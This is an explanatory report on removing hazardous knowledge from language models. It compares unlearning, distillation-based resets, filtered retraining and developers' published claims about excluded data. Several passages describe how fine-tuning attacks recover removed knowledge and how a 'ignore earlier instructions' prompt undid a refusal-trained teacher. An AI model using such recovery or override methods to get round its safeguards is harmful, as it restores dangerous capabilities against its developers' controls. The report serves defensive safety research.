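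The developer could also resume pretraining from a later checkpoint with both a filter and suppression. Glarou and Jaggi found suppression hardest to undo when it began 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, and resuming from that point would mean repeating about 40 per cent of the original run. But their models trained on filtered text from the start, so how well this would work on an unfiltered model is a guess.

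### Unlearning and then distilling

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student would learn the behavior of a teacher that had undergone unlearning without picking up the knowledge still held in the teacher's weights.

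The researchers worked with small models and subjects that are easy to separate. In the language experiment, they trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. In the arithmetic experiment, a model with 300 million weights learned all four operations alongside English text, and they tried to remove multiplication and division. For each experiment they also trained a control model without the unwanted material. Their attack fine-tuned a model on that material for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and at every point they reported the result from whichever rate worked best for the attacker. In the language experiment, the attack used about 8 million tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the number used in pretraining.

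The first experiment tested an ideal case of unlearning, in which the original model was trained to copy the control model's outputs in both English and Korean until their predictions were almost identical. Under attack, the copy regained Korean much faster than the control did. A randomly initialised model trained to copy the same outputs regained Korean about as slowly as the control. Models that behave almost identically can therefore differ greatly in durability, depending on the weights they started from. Even an unlearning method that perfectly reproduced a filtered model's outputs could leave the knowledge easy to recover.

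The researchers then replaced the control teacher with models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. One method trained the model to give every token in its vocabulary equal probability whenever it read Korean. This raised its error on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about the level of uniform guessing, while its error on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. They distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised one of the same size, using the original mixture of English and Korean text. The students were much harder to retrain than their teachers, and in some cases they relearned Korean about as slowly as the filtered control.

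### How durability rises with computation

A full reset takes as many training steps as the original run, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The student starts from

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. The noise has the same distribution as the weights of an untrained model. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its value and gains noise at 6 per cent of normal starting strength. The student then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it recovers 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the wanted subject, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

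The durability scale runs from 0, for the unlearned model, to 1, for a model trained from scratch on filtered data. In the language experiment, durability rose roughly in a straight line with the number of training steps, and about 30 per cent of the steps needed for filtered retraining closed half of the gap. In the arithmetic experiment, durability rose faster at first, but the gain became meaningful only when α reached about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than the amount of shrinking. At α = 0.6, students needed about 35 per cent of the pretraining corpus to recover in the language experiment and 20 per cent in arithmetic.

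Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched the durability of filtered retraining with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The label requirement is small, since the unlearning settings in their appendix imply about 400 Korean documents. The saving in computation is less certain because they count training steps, which leaves out running the teacher on every batch. As a rule of thumb, a training step takes three times as much computation as running a model of the same size once. Including the teacher raises the 60–80 per cent to 80–107 per cent, and raises a full reset from 100 to 133 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the corpus and retrained with less than 101 per cent of the computation needed for training alone.

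On these figures, a developer who still has the original corpus saves at most about a fifth by using the strong form of UNDO and loses money on a full reset. Distillation might get cheaper with better methods. The researchers suspect that their pretraining runs were too short, which would make distillation look slow by comparison. The loss of 4.94 supports this, since it means that the model typically gave the correct English token a probability below 1 per cent. For a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, unlearning beforehand adds almost no cost, though Lee and colleagues tested only students of the same size as their teachers.

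Their test on a published model was less encouraging. They took the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, made it unlearn the WMDP biology or computer-security material, shrank the weights with α at 0.25 and no noise, and distilled on 300 million tokens. The treated models resisted seven kinds of attack better than models that had only been through unlearning. But they scored about 5 points lower on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and stronger resets did much more damage. Their balance of general ability and durability was about the same as that of rival methods.

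| α | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% (chance) |

The researchers attribute the Gemma result to a shortage of computation and data. They trained the student on 300 million tokens, 0.015 per cent of the 2 trillion used to train Gemma. If the 35 per cent figure from the language experiment applied to Gemma, a student at α = 0.6 would need 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many. The Gemma test therefore doesn't show whether a strong reset would work on a model of useful size, and no later work appears to have settled the question.

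*DUET* (2026), a later distillation method, trains a model to imitate a teacher whose prompt tells it to refuse questions on a subject. Telling the teacher to ignore earlier instructions raised its score on questions about Harry Potter from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the ordinary model's 40. The distilled model resisted this instruction better. This result concerns prompts, and the experiment with identical outputs gives good reason not to assume that the distilled model would also resist fine-tuning better.

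### What a teacher's outputs can leak

A student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, so it can learn things that the text does not mention. Suppose a harmless sentence says that a company has a data centre in Dublin, and the teacher has also learned about a secret one in Oslo. Where the sentence says "Dublin", the teacher gives some probability to "Oslo", and a student that copies those probabilities learns about both. Filtering the text would not prevent this, because the sentence contains nothing hazardous.

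In preliminary experiments on a collection of simple children's stories, the team removed the stories on a chosen subject from the distillation text but left the teacher unchanged, and the student still did well on that subject. After making a small teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, they distilled it, and the student quickly relearned the ability. Filtering the distillation text worked well in the language experiment, where Korean and English text rarely overlap, but a story with a tree in it looks much like any other story. Hazardous biology is probably closer to the stories, since it shares most of its vocabulary and context with ordinary biology.

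The published arithmetic results also suggest that the choice of teacher matters. The RMU teacher still answered 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division questions correctly, compared with 1.3 per cent for the teacher trained to spread its predictions evenly, and it had lost more of its ability to add and subtract. The RMU teacher's student resisted the attack better than the teacher did, but much less well than a model retrained on filtered data.

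Researchers disagree about what the unlearning step adds. On one view, methods such as RMU mostly make the model produce noise on text that looks hazardous and leave its other predictions alone. Distilling such a teacher would be equivalent to filtering the text with a crude classifier, and the teacher's predictions on harmless biology text would leak as much hazardous knowledge as before. Members of the team think that small changes in the teacher's predictions on harmless text matter a lot, but they have not measured these changes. A developer could do so by comparing the teacher's probabilities on ordinary biology papers before and after unlearning. If they barely change, the student will probably learn much of what the developer wanted to exclude.

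### Training a new model

Retraining the model with filtering throughout limits its exposure to the hazardous text that the filter misses, about 0.1 billion tokens if the miss rate is 2 per cent. This option has the strongest evidence of any for an already trained model, though the model can still get the excluded information from missed text, related text or the prompt.

A developer paying for a new training run can also use methods stronger than document filtering, such as token filtering, suppression or gradient routing. *Beyond Data Filtering* tested gradient routing on a model with 254 million weights trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. After the researchers deleted the weights reserved for biology, the model relearned the subject more slowly than a strictly filtered model for the first 150 fine-tuning steps.

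The old model can still label documents for the new filter, which is harder for a developer whose best available model is weak. If the labels are imperfect, the developer can lower the classifier's threshold to remove more text. Rathi and Radford found that small increases in labelling errors made a filter much less effective, but that lowering the threshold recovered much of the lost effectiveness when the model was large enough, with some loss of general ability.

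Most developers train new models regularly. Those that can wait to publish weights until their next planned run can filter its data for about 1 per cent of the run's cost, instead of paying for an extra run.

### Putting excluded material back on purpose

Rathi and Radford propose the opposite repair, which is to train the excluded material back into a filtered model for vetted users. They cite their experiment on delayed filters as evidence that this would be efficient.

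The models in that experiment were trained on unfiltered text first and filtered text afterwards, whereas a restored model would be trained in the reverse order. The experiment therefore shows that early exposure has a lasting effect, but not how well a model learns a subject introduced late in training. If the early part of training matters most, late restoration might even be less complete, as it was, slightly, in Baek and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

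The fine-tuning attacks are better evidence that restoration can work, since they have brought back medical and viral knowledge at small scale. For the 550-billion-token run, one pass over the 5.7 billion tokens that the narrowest filter removes would add about 1 per cent to the computation, or roughly 650 dollars. One pass over the 47 billion tokens that the keyword list alone removes would add 8.5 per cent, or 5,300 dollars. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text to protect general ability would double these figures, and the developer would have to repeat the post-training. Nobody has checked whether a single pass restores everything the model would have learned in normal pretraining.

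Restoring the excluded knowledge can be much easier for the developer than for an attacker only because the developer already has the excluded text, sorted and labelled. An attacker with the same text would need about as much computation as the developer. The developer therefore has to guard the removed documents as carefully as the restored weights.

A developer that already has an unfiltered base model can serve it to vetted users from its own computers and release a newly trained or distilled model to the public. The existing model was trained on the hazardous data, so the developer doesn't need to restore that knowledge for vetted users.

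### Choosing a retrofit

If the weights will stay private, unlearning combined with screening of requests and answers is a reasonable measure until the developer trains its next model, whose data should be filtered from the first training step. The developer should repeat the unlearning after any further training and refuse fine-tuning jobs on the excluded subject.

If the weights will be public and the knowledge could contribute to serious harm, the developer should train a new model on filtered data, or add the filter to the next planned run and hold back the current weights. Neither unlearning nor a short stage of training on filtered data is an adequate substitute. If the developer already plans to distil a smaller public model, it should first apply unlearning to the larger model, then filter the distillation text and start the student from random weights rather than from an unfiltered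 model.

A developer with enough compute for only part of a training run should choose a partial reset over a rollback or continued pretraining, and should use at least a third of the original run's compute for it. If general ability does not recover, the reset was too strong for that amount of retraining. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint makes sense mainly when the training logs show that little hazardous text came before it.

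The advice on unlearning and on training from scratch is based on measurements in models with about 7 billion weights, though these were made only on proxies for hazardous knowledge. The preference for partial resets comes from experiments on models with 100 to 300 million weights, using subjects that are easier to separate than dangerous and ordinary biology, and the recommended third of a run is extrapolated from those experiments. The advice against continued pretraining and most rollbacks is inferred from prediction errors and studies of early exposure, because no one has run a fine-tuning attack on a model produced by either method.

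## Checking a developer's claim that hazardous data was excluded

Outsiders rarely see a model's training data, so users and regulators have to rely on what the developer publishes about it. A developer that says "we filtered harmful data" may have filtered the data at every stage of training and checked the result against a comparison model, or may have removed only personal details and pornography. Four disclosures from 2025 and 2026 cover most of that range.

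### What four developers disclosed

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment in which the researchers pretrained pairs of models. One model in each pair trained on the full corpus, and the other on a corpus from which a classifier had removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both trained on the same number of examples. The unfiltered model scored 33.7 per cent on WMDP questions and the filtered one 30.8. The researchers call this a 33 per cent reduction because the lead over the 25 per cent expected from guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The drop in the score itself was only 2.9 points, and the unfiltered model's score was already low. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, prose or code. Chen and colleagues don't say how large the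 models were beyond "medium", what share of the text they removed, or whether Anthropic has trained any released Claude model this way. They leave fine-tuning attacks to future work.

The model card for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, describes a pretraining filter for harmful text, especially on biosecurity, that OpenAI first built for GPT-4o. OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and it still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. This is the right sort of test for how dangerous an attacker could make an open-weight model, but it doesn't show how durable the filter is. The lower performance could come from the filter, the model's modest size or a weak attack. To separate these, OpenAI would have to run the same attack on an otherwise identical model trained without the filter.

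The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the company Reflection's first open-weight model, which has 501 billion weights. Reflection lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" among its safety measures. The details cover duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and Reflection adds that future filtering will look for individual harms, so the filter apparently did not target weapons knowledge. Later in the same chapter, Reflection says it keeps collections of exploits, malware source code and attackers' working methods out of the training data, but doesn't say whether this applies to pretraining, mid-training or only post-training. The chapter has headings for prompt injection, red teaming and outside hacking tests, but none for fine-tuning attacks.

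Beam's scores fit the narrow reading of its filter. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, it scored 61 per cent, the highest of 13 open-weight models. A score of 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was one of the 13, and no model scored below 48.3 per cent, so OpenAI's filter either left a good deal of practical pathogen knowledge in place or left the model able to reason its way to the answers. Beam's main protection is refusal, which an attacker with the weights can train away. It declined 64.6 per cent of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate of the 13.

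Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is the most recent open model whose developer removed some of its training data and published a comparison. According to the company's explanation, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. It removed both for the open release and kept general coding work.

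| Disclosure | Excluded material | Stages named | Evidence | Fine-tuning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | Text on weapons of mass destruction | Pretraining, from scratch | Weapons-proxy score of 33.7% without the filter, 30.8% with it | Left to future work |
| gpt-oss | Harmful text, mainly on biosecurity | Pretraining | Ability after hostile fine-tuning, compared with other models | Yes, by OpenAI |
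| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Security-related text and tasks | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | Hacking score of 90.5% without the cuts, 81.0% with them | None mentioned in Maier's account |
| Beam | Personal data, sexual content, offensive hacking material | Pretraining for the first two, none for the third | Tests of the finished model | No heading for one |

### Why Kimi's lower score does not show durability

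The title of AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) is accurate, but readers could take it to mean that the new model is worse at hacking than the previous one. The released model solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test, against 90.5 for a version trained without the cuts. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57 points that the new training would otherwise have added, or about a sixth. The most likely reason the reduction was small is that writing exploits draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to keep.

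Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain. Constantin also reports a score of 85.7 per cent for a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. All four figures fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved, and no smaller number of tasks fits them. If the test is that small, the whole effect of the exclusion is two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. A test of 42 or 63 tasks could give the same percentages and would be somewhat stronger evidence.

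The score also depends on the test. Kimi K3 succeeds a third of the time on Moonshot's test, which gives the model the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts to get its own code running on the target. NIST, the US standards agency, looked for the same outcome with a different set of tasks, and K3 failed in all 41 samples. The most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

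Even a large and certain drop would not show how much fine-tuning it takes to get from 81.0 back to 90.5. The two published scores are compatible with a few hundred examples or many thousands. Lee and colleagues' copied models behaved like a filtered model but relearned Korean much faster than it did.

Some evidence points to the lower end. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", and Maier's account places the removals only in mid-training and reinforcement learning. If Moonshot excluded nothing from K3's pretraining, the filtering for K3.1 Pro began after the model had already trained on years of public writing about software vulnerabilities. This assumption about K3 is an inference that nobody outside the company can check. It is also unclear why a post-trained version of K3 would have new mid-training data. Moonshot may have gone back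 to an earlier copy of K3, or it may count some further text training as part of the update.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that defenders also benefit from open access. But by Moonshot's own numbers, DeepSeek's open model scores between the trimmed and untrimmed versions, so an attacker who recovered the missing 9.5 points would have a stronger open hacking model than DeepSeek's. Moonshot's argument therefore depends on the exclusion lasting.

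According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the weights have been public since early November. Outsiders can therefore run the fine-tuning attack, though it is expensive on a model with about 3 trillion weights, and they don't have the untrimmed version for comparison. Moonshot does, and it could publish both models' learning curves under the same attack without releasing another model.

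### How excluded knowledge gets back in

The Kimi case shows that a model can gain a hazardous ability through reinforcement learning, which a document filter can't block. A reinforcement-learning task may contain no hazardous text, but the model writes its own attempts and is rewarded for the ones that work. A developer can therefore remove all hazardous text from its corpus and still train the ability in, so a claim about "training data" needs to cover tasks as well as text.

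Hazardous content can also enter through synthetic text, since developers now use language models to write or rewrite much of the material in the later stages of training. Reflection, for example, had one model generate reasoning about safety requests and another rewrite it. Filters may handle such text badly, because a classifier is reliable only on text like the examples its developers tested it on. When Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on model-written documents, a large model following written instructions did best. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. A filter that passes its tests on web pages could likewise fail on synthetic text.

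Another company's model may also have written some of the training text. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If such borrowing is common, a developer's filter covers only part of its model's training data, and the rest depends on what another company's model learned in training.

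A developer can filter a teacher model's written answers like any other document. If the student copies the teacher's probabilities, however, filtering does not stop the leaks, so the teacher itself must be free of hazardous knowledge. Reflection trained Beam this way, using two of its own models as teachers, one trained for general ability and one for safety. The safety teacher had become 8.3 per cent better at refusing harmful requests during reinforcement learning, but the merged model lost 4.4 per cent on the same measure. These figures measure refusals rather than knowledge, but they show that a final distillation step can partly reverse the effects of earlier training.

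### Questions to ask

A developer could answer these in a page without publishing its corpus.

1. What did the filter look for, and how much did it remove? "Harmful content" in the Beam report turns out to mean mainly personal and sexual material. A test score for the classifier is not enough, as Chen and colleagues' second check shows. The developer has to train a model on the filtered data and measure it.

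2. Did the filter run from the first token? Anthropic's did. A filter that starts late loses much of its effect, as Rathi and Radford found.

3. Did mid-training, continued pretraining and post-training data pass through the same filter? Reflection describes its filter under pretraining, while its mid-training mix has a category for "STEM and Other Niche Knowledge", which is where technical hazards would be likeliest to turn up.

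4. Whose weights did the run start from? A new version number can hide an old base model. The answer has to go back to random initialisation, since one unfiltered ancestor is enough to turn whole-run filtering into late-stage filtering.

5. Which models wrote the synthetic data, set the tasks or served as teachers, and had anyone filtered their training data?

6. What is the comparison model? Moonshot has published a score for something like an unfiltered twin, but its account describes no never-exposed control, with security material excluded from the start.

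7. Has anyone fine-tuned the model on the excluded subject, for how long, and what happened to the twin under the same attack? Tests of a model with its refusals intact can't stand in for this. Reflection gave ten novices Beam and ten novices Kimi K3, and asked them to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. None of them could retrain the model, so the trial has little bearing on an attacker who can.

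Outsiders can test the released model's knowledge without the developer's help. A high score refutes a claim that the model lacks hazardous knowledge, but a low score doesn't confirm it, partly because some tests mark a refusal as a wrong answer, as Reflection's pathogen test did.

When a developer leaves out details about the exclusion, someone deciding about open weights should assume the less durable case. If the developer mentions filtering only in pretraining, they should assume the later training data was unfiltered. If it mentions filtering only in late stages, they should assume the base model was trained on all the hazardous data. If it reports no fine-tuning attack, the exclusion's durability is unknown, no matter how far the benchmark score fell.
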